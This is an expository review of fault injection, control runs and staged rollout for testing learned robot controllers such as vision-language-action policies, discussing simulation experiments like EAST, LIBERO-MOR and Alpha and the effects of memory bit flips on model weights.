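# Fault injection and staged rollout for testing learned robot controllers

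## Learned controllers, faults and stages of release

Fault injection tests a system by deliberately causing a chosen fault and recording how the system responds. Engineers began doing this to computers in the 1970s by shorting connections on circuit boards, and later used software to corrupt memory and messages. Staged rollout releases a product in steps, each of which exposes it to a little more real-world use. Developers now have reason to use both methods on robots whose controllers are trained on data.

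A learned controller, usually called a policy, is a function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Nobody can tell from a policy's numerical weights what an arm will do when its camera lags or one of its joints wears out, so testers have to introduce such faults and watch what the arm does.

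### One control cycle and where faults enter it

When a robot arm puts a cup on a plate, a camera records an image, and the policy computes a command from the image, the current joint positions and perhaps a written instruction. The motors carry out the command, the cup moves, and the next image shows the cup in its new place. This is closed-loop operation, in which each action changes what the robot senses next, so small errors can build up. A grip slightly off centre tilts the cup, the tilted cup looks less like the cups in the training data, and the next command may be further off than the last.

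In *EAST*, a framework for injecting faults into simulated robots, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) write the cycle as three functions. The sensors turn the state of the world at time t into an observation, oₜ = ψ(sₜ). The policy turns the observation into an action, aₜ = π(oₜ). The physics of the scene then produces the next state from the current state and the action, sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, aₜ). One policy in their experiments, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), takes three colour camera streams and 14 joint readings from a two-armed robot and outputs a sequence of upcoming joint positions at once, so a single bad image can affect several commands before the policy processes another image.

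Faults can enter at six places. For each place, the table gives an example fault for the arm with the cup and lists the faults that Tian and colleagues inject there.

| Place | What can go wrong with the arm | Faults that Tian and colleagues inject |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera lags, or dirt hides the cup | A mask over the target object in the image |
| Instruction | A word goes missing from the text | Removal of the target's name; a swap of two objects or two arms |
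| Computation | A bit flip (one stored binary digit changes) alters a weight of the policy | None |
| Command | The signal to the gripper arrives late or wrong | A false gripper command; a delay to one arm; a badly timed release during a handover |
| Body | A joint locks or a motor weakens | None |
| Surroundings | The plate has moved, or the cup is wet | A shift in an object's position; a change in its friction |

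How to interpret a result depends on where the fault enters the system. A corrupted image passes through the policy, which may compensate for the fault or make its effect worse. A false gripper command enters after the policy has produced its output, so the policy receives evidence of the fault only in later observations. Some policies also lack certain entry points. ACT takes no written instruction, so Tian and colleagues could inject instruction faults only into their other policy, the Robotics Diffusion Transformer (RDT).

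### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three basic terms. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose the arm's camera has a damaged memory cell. The fault is dormant until the camera stores part of an image in that cell and some pixels are wrong, which is an error. When the camera delivers the image, the camera has failed, and its failure is a fault for the policy. The problem may spread through the command and the motors until the cup lands on the floor, at which point the whole robot has failed. The problem may also stop before then. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system,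 because something overwrites them or no later step needs the wrong data. In a robot, however, the next good image replaces the bad one, but the cup stays where the arm has already moved it, and the policy has to continue from there.

The same paper sorts faults by eight criteria, including whether the cause is natural or human and whether the fault arises in development or in use, and arrives at 31 likely combinations. For testing robots, the most important distinction is between accidental and malicious faults. A malicious fault from outside is an attack. In one of the paper's examples, a person heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer so that the resulting errors defeat its security. A broken fan might cause the same errors by accident. Accidental faults occur at some rate, which engineers can try to estimate, but an attacker picks the moment and place that do the most damage. Engineers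 can therefore learn something about accidents from an average over randomly chosen faults, but very little about attacks.

A perturbation is any deliberate change to the conditions of a test, and many perturbations, such as new lighting or an unfamiliar tablecloth, involve no defect. Tian and colleagues observe that such changes need not correspond to any defined safety fault or indicate which safety requirement to check. The boundary between faults and ordinary perturbations is partly a convention. Tian and colleagues count a displaced object as a fault in a test that ties the displacement to a stated safety concern, but a benchmark of general robustness could include the same displacement as everyday variation.

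### The four parts of an experiment

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe a fault-injection experiment in terms of four sets, whose initials spell FARM. F is the faults to inject. A, for activation, is what the system is doing when they occur, which matters because a fault in an idle part has no effect. R is the readouts, or raw records, from each run. M is the measures computed from the other three. For the arm, F might be camera delays of several lengths, and A the tasks and kitchen layouts. R might be the images, commands, joint positions and contact forces, and M the share of runs in which the arm hit something.

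Leaving out any of the four makes a result hard to use. "The arm survived 90% of camera faults" means little without the tasks, since a delay that is harmless while the arm waits may be serious while it pours. The readouts also have to show that the fault took effect. When Arlat and colleagues want to know how well a system handles errors, they set aside runs in which the injected fault never became an error. Similarly, a realised fault is one that the records confirm, not merely one that the tester requested.

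Arlat and colleagues' central measure is coverage, the probability that a protective mechanism responds correctly once a fault has occurred. If N(t) of n independent runs show the correct reaction by time t, the estimate is C(t) = N(t)/n. Coverage depends on time because a late reaction may be useless. It need not reach 1, however long the tester waits, because the mechanism misses some faults. Reactions that would have come after recording stops are not counted, so the estimate tends to understate eventual coverage. To keep bias low, they recommend drawing both the faults and the activities at random from those the system will meet in use.

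### Testing code that handles errors

Coverage applies only to systems that have a mechanism for handling faults. Arlat and colleagues had in mind systems with parts dedicated to this task, which are hard to test because they seldom run in normal operation. Injection gives these parts faults to handle, so developers can find and correct mistakes in them and estimate how often they work.

Powell, Arlat and colleagues at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, France, applied the method to a robot with conventional software. *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems* describes their tests of the lowest software layer of Dala, an experimental planetary rover. This layer runs the wheels, laser range finder, map, obstacle avoidance and a simulated antenna. Higher layers can send it requests at any moment, even when obeying would be dangerous. For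 instance, a robot with an arm should not drive fast while the arm is out. The layer has to refuse such a request or interrupt whatever conflicts with it.

The team wrote one valid script for a mission in which the rover drives to given coordinates, takes photographs and communicates with an orbiter. They then mutated the script at random by deleting a request, inserting an extra one or changing the order of two. Of the 300 resulting scripts, 293 would run. The team used a simulated rover because so many runs needed automation and because hostile sequences could make a real rover behave dangerously. A program checked the logs of requests and replies against 21 safety properties, such as the rule that a module must complete an initialisation before it executes anything else. The verdict did not depend on whether the rover finished its mission, since a mutated script might not describe a sensible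 one.

Three versions of the software went through the same scripts. The share of runs without a hang or an apparent mistake in enforcing the rules was 74.1% for the established version, 72.7% for an early rewrite with formal design tools, and 95.9% for a later rewrite that included corrections prompted by these tests. In the early rewrite, one family of protections never fired because the developers had accidentally left its component out. The later rewrite still had 11 runs with apparent misses. Powell and colleagues traced these by hand to the checking, because the log can reverse the order of two nearly simultaneous events. They concede that a real miss could also look correct in the log, and nobody would then have a reason to investigate it. They also hold that simulation cannot fully replace tests on the real rover. Those tests, run without injected faults, can reveal timing problems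 and sensor inaccuracies that are hard to model.

### Why learned controllers are harder to test

Dala's software could refuse a request and report why, but a learned policy in its basic form turns every observation into an action. It outputs a motor command even when the camera image is black, so the tester has no error handler to exercise. The arm may still succeed, since a policy that receives fresh images may well correct for a nudged cup without any code written for that case. Developers can also add a monitor and a fallback controller, which is simpler, checked separately, and able to take over or stop the robot. The older methods apply directly to these added parts.

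Learned controllers also lack a full specification of the right action. People could list the requests that Dala's software must refuse, but no one can list the correct 14 joint positions for every possible image of a kitchen, and in most scenes many different movements would work. Software testers call a means of telling right behaviour from wrong an oracle, and the lack of a usable one the oracle problem. Tian and colleagues work around it with narrow rules that a simulator can check, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle or a maximum contact force. Metamorphic testing instead compares related runs. For example, if a cup and plate both move ten centimetres to the left, the arm's path should move with them. Both methods catch some wrong behaviour without defining the right behaviour. Even Dala's explicit rules had gaps. The established version let any initialisation request interrupt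 any activity, but its documentation omitted this, and the checker marked the behaviour as wrong.

In written code, a tester can often see that one branch handles a whole range of inputs and try only a few values from it. The tester can't see such ranges in a neural network. Training shapes the network's responses to situations like those in the data and leaves its responses elsewhere largely to chance. An arm that copes with both a short and a long camera delay may therefore still fail with a delay in between, or with a short delay in dim light. There are soon too many combinations to test them all.

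The last difficulty is that robots in a fleet can share the same fault. Engineers have long protected computers against hardware faults by running identical copies side by side, assuming that hardware fails independently. Avižienis and colleagues explain that this does not work for reproducible design mistakes, which every copy contains; tolerating those requires separately designed versions. Robots that run the same policy share the same weights, so a reflection on a steel counter that leads one arm to misjudge a distance will tend to mislead the others. Ordinary software has this weakness too, but it is worse for a policy because the effects of a repair are harder to predict. A programmer can change one line and reason about what else depends on it, whereas retraining can shift behaviour in situations unrelated to the defect.

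### Release in stages

*Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, by Arlat and Moraes, points out that fault injection results are conditional. They describe what happens given a fault, and usually leave out how often faults occur. In the paper's example, 150 faults are injected into each of three modules, and the system detects 350 of the 450, or 78%. But if 80% of real faults arise in the first module, where detection is weakest, the system would detect only 69% of real faults. Injecting more faults would not reveal that 80%, which has to come from knowledge of how the modules fail in use.

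Developers use staged rollout to deal with problems they cannot test for before release. A developer may start in shadow mode, running the policy on live sensor data and recording its outputs without carrying them out. A few robots then work in a narrow operating domain, meaning a limited set of places, conditions and tasks, often with a safety operator who can take over or stop them. The next stage begins only when the robots have met a written condition, called the gate. Setting that condition is a separate statistical problem. If the records show poor performance, the developer can return to an earlier stage or an earlier version of the policy, which is called a rollback. Small early stages limit how many robots an undiscovered shared defect can affect. Their records also begin to supply the fault rates that fault injection does not provide, although a small number of robots will encounter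 few rare events.

### Task success and safety

Injection experiments and gates both need a definition of a good run, and for a robot arm a single score is not enough. Suppose a two-armed robot has to pass a block from its left hand to its right. The left gripper opens too early, but the right one catches the block as it slips, and the block ends up where it should. This run passes a check of the final state but breaks a rule that the left hand must hold on until the right hand is ready.

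Task success depends on whether the robot reached the goal state, while safety covers every moment on the way there. Tian and colleagues count a run as safe only if every applicable rule holds at every time step, so a single breach is a violation. Their examples include early release in a handover, and 82 of their valid runs completed the task despite a violation. A run can also fail the task without being unsafe. An arm that stops when its camera goes dark fails to deliver the cup but may not break any safety rule. A test that scored only deliveries would rank it below an arm that kept moving without vision and happened to reach the plate.

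## Simulation experiments with faulty sensing and commands

A simulated robot and its policy are usually two programs that exchange observations and commands as messages. Testers can place a third program, a wrapper, between them to change messages in either direction without changing the policy's weights. The simulator still holds the true position of every object, so testers can compare what happened with what the policy received. A dropped cup does no damage in simulation, so testers can do thousands of runs.

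### How the wrapper alters a message

To delay observations, the wrapper keeps recent images in a queue. At step t it stores the new image oₜ and passes the policy the image from k steps earlier. For the first k steps no such image exists, so the tester has to decide what the policy gets instead, often the oldest image available. The wrapper delays commands by queuing the policy's outputs in the same way. An instruction normally stays the same throughout a run, so the wrapper can change the text once, before the policy starts.

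The table gives a formula for each common fault, with a prime marking the altered message. The examples come from Tian and colleagues and three other works. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) tests a language model that plans an arm's movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven VLAs. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how perturbations affect several VLAs and then trains a more tolerant one.

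| Fault | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Late observation | o′ₜ = oₜ₋ₖ | Joy requests lags of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds |
| Covered image | o′ₜ = m·oₜ + (1 − m)·c, where m is 0 on covered pixels and 1 elsewhere, and c is the cover | Chen and colleagues cover 10, 20 or 40% of the image |
| Noisy joint reading | q′ₜ = qₜ + εₜ, where εₜ is random | Chen and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 radians |
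| Altered instruction | ℓ′ = g(ℓ), where g edits the text | Tian and colleagues swap "container" and "plate" |
| Dropped command | a′ₜ = bₜ·aₜ, where bₜ is 0 with probability p and otherwise 1 | Chen and colleagues set p to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 |
| Biased command | a′ₜ = aₜ + b, where b is constant | Joy pushes each target position outwards, beyond the arm's reach |
| Noisy command | a′ₜ = aₜ + εₜ | Chen and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 |
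| Late command | a′ₜ = aₜ₋ₖ | Chen and colleagues set k to 1, 3 or 5 steps |

Replacing a dropped command with zeros can have quite different physical effects, depending on what the command controls. Chen and colleagues do this in a simulator where each command sets how far the gripper should move during the next step, so zeros make the arm stand still for a moment. ACT, one of the two policies in EAST, outputs target joint positions, so zeros would send every joint towards its zero angle, possibly in one large movement.

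Many policies also output several commands at once. In LIBERO-MOR, the arm carries out up to ten steps before the policy processes another image, so a single corrupted image may alter ten commands or none, depending on when it arrives. Delays also need a stated unit. In one example, Tian and colleagues delay one arm's commands by four calls to the program that generates actions, and the length of that delay in seconds depends on how often the program runs.

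### Realised faults, control runs and replays

A requested camera delay may never take effect. The queue may hold too few old images, the run may end before the delay starts, or the message may bypass the wrapper. Tian and colleagues therefore specify which records must confirm that each fault occurred. For a gripper fault, these can include the commands requested by the test, issued by the software and observed by the simulator. If the records do not confirm the change on the intended target and within a set tolerance, the run is invalid and does not count as evidence about safety.

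In the records pooled from three experiments, the false gripper command was the only fault with invalid runs (328 of 1,045). A tester who included those runs could have credited the policies with surviving a fault that never reached the gripper.

A realised fault may still not lead to a dangerous situation. For example, if the arm drops the block on the way to a handover, the run can't test how the policy handles a fault in the handover's timing. Tian and colleagues use the term "challenge" for the dangerous situation that a fault is meant to create, and they record separately whether the policy encountered it.

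Policies also fail without any fault. UniVLA, the weakest of Chen and colleagues' seven policies, fails 21% of its tasks under normal conditions. A control run has the same settings as the faulted run and the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, but no effective fault. With yᵢ equal to 1 if run i breaks a safety rule and 0 if it does not, the effect of the fault over n pairs is

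Δ = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ with the fault − yᵢ without it).

The most informative control keeps the wrapper running with the fault set to have no effect, such as a delay of zero steps. If the wrapper slightly shrinks every image it passes on, the shrinking occurs in both runs and cancels out in the comparison. If the control ran without the wrapper, the tester would mistakenly attribute the effects of the shrinking to the fault.

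Replays check whether the outcome depends on anything the tester has failed to control. If repeating a run with identical settings and seeds gives a different outcome, the difference between a faulted run and its control may also be due to chance. Replaying a run with a new policy seed shows whether a violation depended on one particular random draw. Tian and colleagues replayed eight selected runs ten times each with new policy seeds, and all 80 replays reproduced the original safety-relevant behaviour. Five of the eight runs used ACT, which normally outputs the same commands for the same input, so a new seed may have changed little. The other three are better evidence because they used RDT, which starts from random numbers each time it generates actions.

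### EAST's eight faults

Tian and colleagues based their faults on published reports of hazards and failures. They started with 107 reports from 15 papers and kept 81 that described either a safety consequence or a dangerous condition that software could detect without knowing whether the task had succeeded. Two experts checked how the reports were matched to the faults.

A simulated two-armed robot was tested on six tasks: handing over a block, hitting a block with a hammer, putting a container on a plate, setting out a burger and fries, opening a microwave door and adjusting a bottle. Two policies, ACT and RDT, each attempted all six with weights released by the simulator's developers. Eight faults, six tasks and two policies would make 96 combinations, but only 74 were possible because ACT takes no instruction and only one task includes a handover.

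The first experiment tested each fault in 200 runs. Each faulted run had a control run, in which the fault had no effect, and an exact replay, making 4,800 runs in total. The fault took effect in all 1,600 faulted runs, all 1,600 replays matched, and none of the 1,600 control runs raised a false alarm. The faulted runs ended as follows.

| Fault | Broke a safety rule | Met the challenge safely | Failed only the task |
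|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over the target object | 85 | 65 | 50 |
| Target's name missing from the instruction | 67 | 99 | 34 |
| Two objects or arms swapped in the instruction | 67 | 99 | 34 |
| Object moved | 68 | 48 | 84 |
| Friction changed | 68 | 98 | 34 |
| False gripper command | 76 | 27 | 97 |
| Commands to one arm delayed | 68 | 95 | 37 |
| Release at the wrong time in a handover | 200 | 0 | 0 |
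| All | 699 | 531 | 370 |

The policies broke a safety rule in 44% of all runs. They encountered the challenge in 1,230 runs, which is the sum of the first two columns. The 370 runs in the last column therefore failed before the fault could endanger anything, so they do not measure how well the policies cope with it. Among the runs that reached the challenge, 57% had a violation.

The handover fault raises that figure considerably. It makes one hand let go before the other is ready, which the rule forbids, so the fault is nearly a violation by itself. Without the 200 runs with this fault, the share among runs that met the challenge falls to 48%.

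The counts for the two instruction faults are also odd. Both gave 67 violations, 99 safe runs and 34 task failures, which are close to two sixths, three sixths and one sixth of 200. The results for the friction fault were almost identical. There were six tasks, so one would expect these counts if two tasks always ended in a violation, three always ended safely and one always failed, whatever the fault. This explanation is a guess, because Tian and colleagues group these results by fault, but results by task would settle it.

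### Zeros that follow from a definition

They later compared five methods, running 600 tests with each. Two used none of EAST's faults. One of these only ran the tasks, and the other used domain randomisation, in which the simulator randomly varies features of the scene within preset ranges. Neither method produced any violations, which at first sight is strong evidence that the faults caused the violations elsewhere.

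Clean runs and runs with domain randomisation seem to record no safety failures because of how the term is defined. Tian and colleagues count a safety failure only if the policy encountered the injected challenge and then broke a rule. Neither method injects a challenge, so both also score zero for exposure to one. An arm could drop every object it picked up in these runs and the count of safety failures would still be zero. The control runs in the first experiment may have the same problem. They show that the software does not attribute failures to a fault that had no effect, but they may not show how often ACT and RDT break the rules when no fault affects them.

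That rate without faults is the second term in the formula for Δ. Tian and colleagues do not report it, so it is unknown how many of the 699 violations would have happened anyway. The rate would be easy to measure, because the simulator has the state at every step and the same rules could be applied to the clean runs.

One of their examples shows why the missing rate matters. RDT's task was to place a container on a plate, but the fault changed the instruction to placing the plate on the container. The arm still completed the original task, but it broke a rule against releasing the container more than 5 centimetres horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically from the plate's centre. The software logged the violation at position 1 of the run and the success at position 121. Such an early violation could be an effect of the reversed text, or it could happen at the start of every RDT attempt. A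 clean run under the same rule would show which explanation is right.

### Successful but unsafe runs

In the later comparison, three methods injected EAST's faults, and the robot broke a rule in 627 of their 1,661 valid runs. It also completed its task in 281 of those 627 runs (45%), so a test that checked only the final state would have recorded nearly half of the unsafe runs as successes. This finding does not depend on the missing rate, because it holds whatever caused the violations.

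EAST spreads its tests over tasks, policies and faults, and removes duplicates. The simplest alternative draws valid tests at random. A third method applies the first suitable fault each time, with a typical setting. All three choose all their tests before the first run, so earlier results do not affect later tests, unlike in the guided searches described in a later section.

Random valid tests found violations in 36.1% of valid runs, about the same as EAST's 35.3%, and the 95% confidence interval for the paired difference includes zero. Random tests also exposed 39 distinct kinds of unsafe behaviour, compared with 27 for EAST. Choosing the first suitable fault gave the highest violation rate, 41.3%, but exposed only eight kinds because it covered 12 of the 74 combinations.

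EAST had better coverage than random selection. In each of five repetitions, it generated tests for all 74 combinations and obtained valid evidence for 63, while random selection obtained valid evidence for 53 to 59. A team therefore has more reason to prefer EAST to random valid tests if it has to show a reviewer which faults it tried on which tasks, but little reason if it wants a varied collection of failures to fix.

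### Design errors in Alpha

Joy, an independent engineer, studied a different arrangement, in which the language model Llama-3 receives the positions of some blocks and writes a plan for moving the red one, and ordinary control software carries out the plan. For comparison, a script computes a similar plan. Each planner went through the same 75 simulated runs: 10 without a fault, 15 with each of four faults, and 5 with two faults at once. Several things went wrong, and Joy reports most of them openly, so the experiment is a useful guide to what can go wrong elsewhere.

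The lag in the scene data was meant to grow from 0.56 to 1.5 seconds. However, the simulation had run for only half a second (120 steps of 1/240 second) when the planner requested the scene, so all 15 runs used the oldest stored observation, which was half a second old. The block had dropped 2.5 centimetres onto the table in that time, so the planner received a height that was 2.5 centimetres too high. The gripper tolerates an error of about 3.5 centimetres, and both planners succeeded every time.

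Plotting these results against the requested lag instead of the recorded realised lag would wrongly suggest that the robot copes with a delay of 1.5 seconds. A longer queue would not have made the test much more informative, because the planner receives the scene only once and the block then lies still. Testing how a delay affects a robot requires something that moves while the robot is working.

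The fault in the planner's output had a worse problem because it could not affect the script. It damages the plan that Llama-3 writes in JSON, a structured text format. A checking program rejects the damaged text, and the arm does not move. The script passes its plan along inside the program and never produces such text. The script succeeded in all 15 runs and Llama-3 in none.

Over all 75 runs, the script succeeded 48 times and Llama-3 succeeded 33 times (p = 0.0003). The difference of 15 comes entirely from the fault that only Llama-3 could receive. More runs would lower the p-value but would not make the comparison fairer. Joy accepts that this fault tests the text interface and not the model's reasoning. A fair comparison of the planners would require the script to write its plan as JSON too.

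In the other 60 pairs of runs, both planners succeeded in 33 and both failed in 27. Joy concludes that physical faults affect the two equally, but the experiment's design made this result likely. Both planners finish planning before the gripper lifts the block, neither can revise its plan afterward, and the shared random seeds made the block slip in the same runs. The experiment could not have detected whether one planner was better at recovering from a slip.

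The strength of the slip fault depends on how often the software decides whether the block will slip. An earlier version decided at every simulation step. If the chance is p per step, the chance of at least one slip in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 240 steps a second, even a p of 1% gives a 91% chance of a slip within one second. Joy found that the block always slipped, whatever the setting, and changed the software to decide once per lift.

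Some of the stated strengths still do not match the formulas. For slips, the formula gives probabilities of 38, 66 and 95%, but the text gives 27, 52.5 and 86.5%. The observed slips were two, three and four out of five, which fit either set. For damaged plans, the formula gives 46, 73 and 100%, yet Llama-3 failed all 15 times. If the software made one independent decision per plan, the chance of damaging all ten plans at the two lower strengths would be about 0.4%, so the actual rate was probably higher than the requested one.

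Each setting had only five runs, and three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23 to 88%. When the fault pushed target positions out of reach, all five runs with a given planner and fault strength ended with the same placement error because nothing in them varied, so they amount to a single observation.

### Seven policies under the same perturbations

Most comparisons of VLAs use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or closing a drawer. Chen and colleagues applied 22 perturbations to 40 of these tasks, each at three strengths and with five seeds, for a total of 13,200 perturbed runs per policy. They also ran each policy 200 times without perturbations. Ten of the perturbations affect the image, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own position, three the commands and two the surroundings.

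| Policy | Success in clean runs (%) | Success in perturbed runs (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

The share kept is the perturbed success rate divided by the clean one. The best two policies and the worst two rank the same in clean and perturbed runs. In the middle, CogACT is slightly behind AVA-VLA in clean runs but almost nine points ahead in perturbed ones.

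Covering part of the image did the most damage, leaving policies with an average of 33% of their success rate without faults. The average was 39% with false readings of the gripper's position, 48% with late commands and 70% with dropped commands. Dropped commands did less harm than late ones for every policy, probably because the arm misses one small movement, which the policy can make up after the next image. A constant delay makes every movement late, including the closing of the gripper.

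Some policies failed almost completely under a single fault, which their average scores don't show. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% success and AVA-VLA to 1.5%, while the other five policies kept 60 to 73% of their clean success. Under strong motion blur, π0.5 had a success rate of 0.5% and TBD-VLA 64.5%. When the wrapper replaced all of the robot's position readings with zeros, TBD-VLA almost always failed. π0.5 did as well as when only a tenth of the readings were lost, so it apparently makes little use of them. A buyer who knows which faults occur at a site should look at the results for those faults before the overall score.

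The size of the drop from clean to perturbed runs is somewhat suspect. Saving each image as a JPEG at quality 90, which most people would not notice, lowered π0.5's score from 97% to 74.5%. At the mildest strength, all 22 perturbations gave scores between 60.5 and 76%, even though they were very different. The score was 75.5% with one irrelevant object on the table and 93% with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that such reversals may come from chance or incidental benefits, but a 17.5-point difference would rarely arise by chance in 200 runs.

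A simpler possibility is that something other than the injected faults lowered the scores in the perturbed runs. Control runs with the wrapper in place but injecting no faults would reveal this, but Chen and colleagues report only clean runs. Until someone does those control runs, comparisons between policies under the same perturbation are more trustworthy than the total drop in score from clean to perturbed runs. The benchmark also records only task success, so a policy gets credit even when it completes a task unsafely.

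Another benchmark built on the same tasks, *LIBERO-Plus* by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026), varies seven aspects of a test, including the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes of this kind. Rewording the instruction had little effect, and further tests suggested that the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether. An arm given EAST's reversed instruction that still puts the container on the plate may therefore just be repeating what it learned to do in similar scenes, and its success would be poor evidence that it copes with faulty instructions.

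### Why disturbed commands harm some policies more than others

*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) found that controllers trained by reinforcement learning tolerated disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or changed physics. By contrast, Guo and colleagues found that vision-language-action models (VLAs) were most fragile to disturbed actions. They tested several policies with 17 perturbations to actions, observations, surroundings and instructions. With action noise of 0.05, which is 2.5% of the permitted range, the success rate of the policy π0 fell to 52.4%, and at 0.1 it failed completely. Research on reinforcement learning often uses noise of 0.1 or more.

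Guo and colleagues trace the difference to training. A VLA typically learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, which are mostly successful. Suppose it has a small probability ε of making a mistake at each of T steps, and a mistake leads to situations missing from the recordings. It may then go wrong at every later step, which would make the expected number of bad steps about ε·T²/2. A controller that learned by trial and error has made many mistakes in training and can often recover. If recovery takes c steps, the expected number of bad steps is about ε·c·T.

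With ε at 0.001 and c at 3, a task of 100 steps has about 5 bad steps in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Doubling the length of the task raises these to about 20 and 0.6. Disturbed commands cause the kind of mistake that matters here because they move the arm somewhere unfamiliar, while a corrupted image does so only if the policy responds badly to it.

This account is plausible but probably explains only part of the difference. The studies used different robots and tasks. A direct test would train the same arm on the same task in both ways. The ranking also depends on how noise levels are compared. Guo and colleagues express noise as a percentage of the largest permitted value in each category. Noise of 5% spread over thousands of pixels may leave an image recognisable, while 5% noise in a command is passed directly to the arm.

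Chen and colleagues' results show that the ranking is unsettled. In their tests, policies kept 61% of their clean success on average when commands were disturbed, more than when images, instructions or position readings were. With command noise of 0.1, the level at which π0 failed completely, π0.5 kept 68.5%. The two policies are related but different, and 0.1 may not describe the same disturbance in both cases. Chen and colleagues use it as the standard deviation of random noise. If the noise is fresh at each step, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the arm drifts by about σ·√n after n steps. A constant bias b moves it by n·b. After 100 steps at 0.1, if the policy makes no corrections, random noise displaces the arm by the equivalent of about one full-size step, and a constant bias displaces it by ten.

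Guo and colleagues' action category includes noise, bias, random reversals and sudden spikes, while Chen and colleagues' covers noise, delays and dropped commands. A finding that actions are fragile is therefore specific to the faults tested, and a tester should expect it to change with a different set of faults.

Remedies also may not carry over from one fault to another. BYOVLA, a method that paints over distracting parts of the image before the policy receives it, raised success by 22.3 points with dead pixels, but by an average of only 4 points over all visual perturbations and not at all in the other categories. Guo and colleagues continued the policy's training with the most harmful small action errors they could compute, and rewarded it for giving the same commands when the input was corrupted. During training, an algorithm repeatedly selected the perturbation that was doing the most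 damage. Success over the 17 perturbations rose by 12.6 points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA, another policy. BYOVLA's uneven results are a reason not to assume that these gains extend to faults other than these 17.

### What the simulator leaves out

A simulator can pause while the policy computes, which leaves the computing time out of the test. In Joy's experiment, a run with Llama-3 took 15.8 seconds on average, mostly because the model was computing its plan. Simulated time never exceeded 5.25 seconds per run, so the blocks stood still while the model worked. On a physical table, the planning time would have been a longer delay than any that Joy tried to inject. A tester can include this delay by letting the simulation run during the computation, but only after measuring the computing time on the computer that the robot will carry.

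Simulated contact forces can also be unrealistic. An ordinary grasp in Joy's simulator produced 2,000 to 2,600 newtons, about the weight of a 200-kilogram load or more, and far beyond what a small gripper can exert. Joy had to set the threshold for a violent collision at 3,000 newtons to avoid constant alarms, so the absence of alarms in most runs is not evidence that a person's hand would have been safe. Tian and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to rules that a program can check from the simulated state, which excludes long-term effects and physical quantities that the simulator does not model.

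Nearly all of these experiments also inject only one fault at a time. On a physical robot, a loose cable might interrupt the camera and the motor commands together, and a policy that can handle either fault alone might fail when both occur. Joy's five runs per planner with two simultaneous faults are too few to show whether this happens. Simulating worn or locked joints requires a model of the arm's mechanics, and the experiments on damaged bodies cover those faults separately.

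Finally, the tester decides how often each fault occurs. Chen and colleagues give every perturbation the same weight, so disturbed images make up 45% of the overall score and disturbed commands 14%. A test for a warehouse with steady lighting and an unreliable wireless network would need nearly the opposite weights.

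## Experiments with memory errors in the robot's computer

Tian and colleagues injected faults into the policy's inputs and outputs, but not into the computer that runs it. That computer stores the policy as millions or billions of numbers, each a row of bits. Radiation can flip a bit in memory, and an ageing memory cell can stick at 0 or 1. Designers use low voltage to save battery power, but it narrows the margin between a 0 and a 1 and makes flips more likely. The program usually keeps running with the wrong number and reports no error, so engineers call this silent data corruption.

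### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit S, eight exponent bits that form an integer E, and 23 fraction bits that form an integer F. Its value is

(−1)^S · 2^(E − 127) · (1 + F/2^23).

For a weight of 0.5, the stored exponent E is 126 and the fraction F is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to E, and the weight becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by only 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. Six of the eight exponent bits are 1, and flipping any of them makes the weight smaller.

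Robots often store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and power. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical scheme, in which each weight is a whole number of steps from −128 to 127 and the largest weight in each row of the network sets the size of a step. If that weight is 0.5, a step is about 0.004. The worst flip changes a weight by 128 steps, which would turn 0 into about −0.504. A flip can therefore produce a weight about as large as the largest in its row, but not one anywhere near 10^38.

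In the same paper, ten or more random bit flips led to invalid numbers in one VLA that used a 16-bit floating-point format. One in 16 random flips hits the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, so ten flips include at least one such hit about half the time. With 8-bit integers, 300 random flips barely changed the same VLA's commands.

### Imitating the errors in software

Testers can simulate memory errors without a damaged chip by using a program that reads a stored number, flips a bit and writes the number back. The program can change a weight before the run starts, and the error then affects every command. It has to change intermediate values during the run, because the network recomputes them from each image. A temporary error in an intermediate value affects one pass through the network, but a stuck memory cell corrupts every pass. If the error occurs during training, the learning algorithm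 may repair the damage because it is still adjusting the weights.

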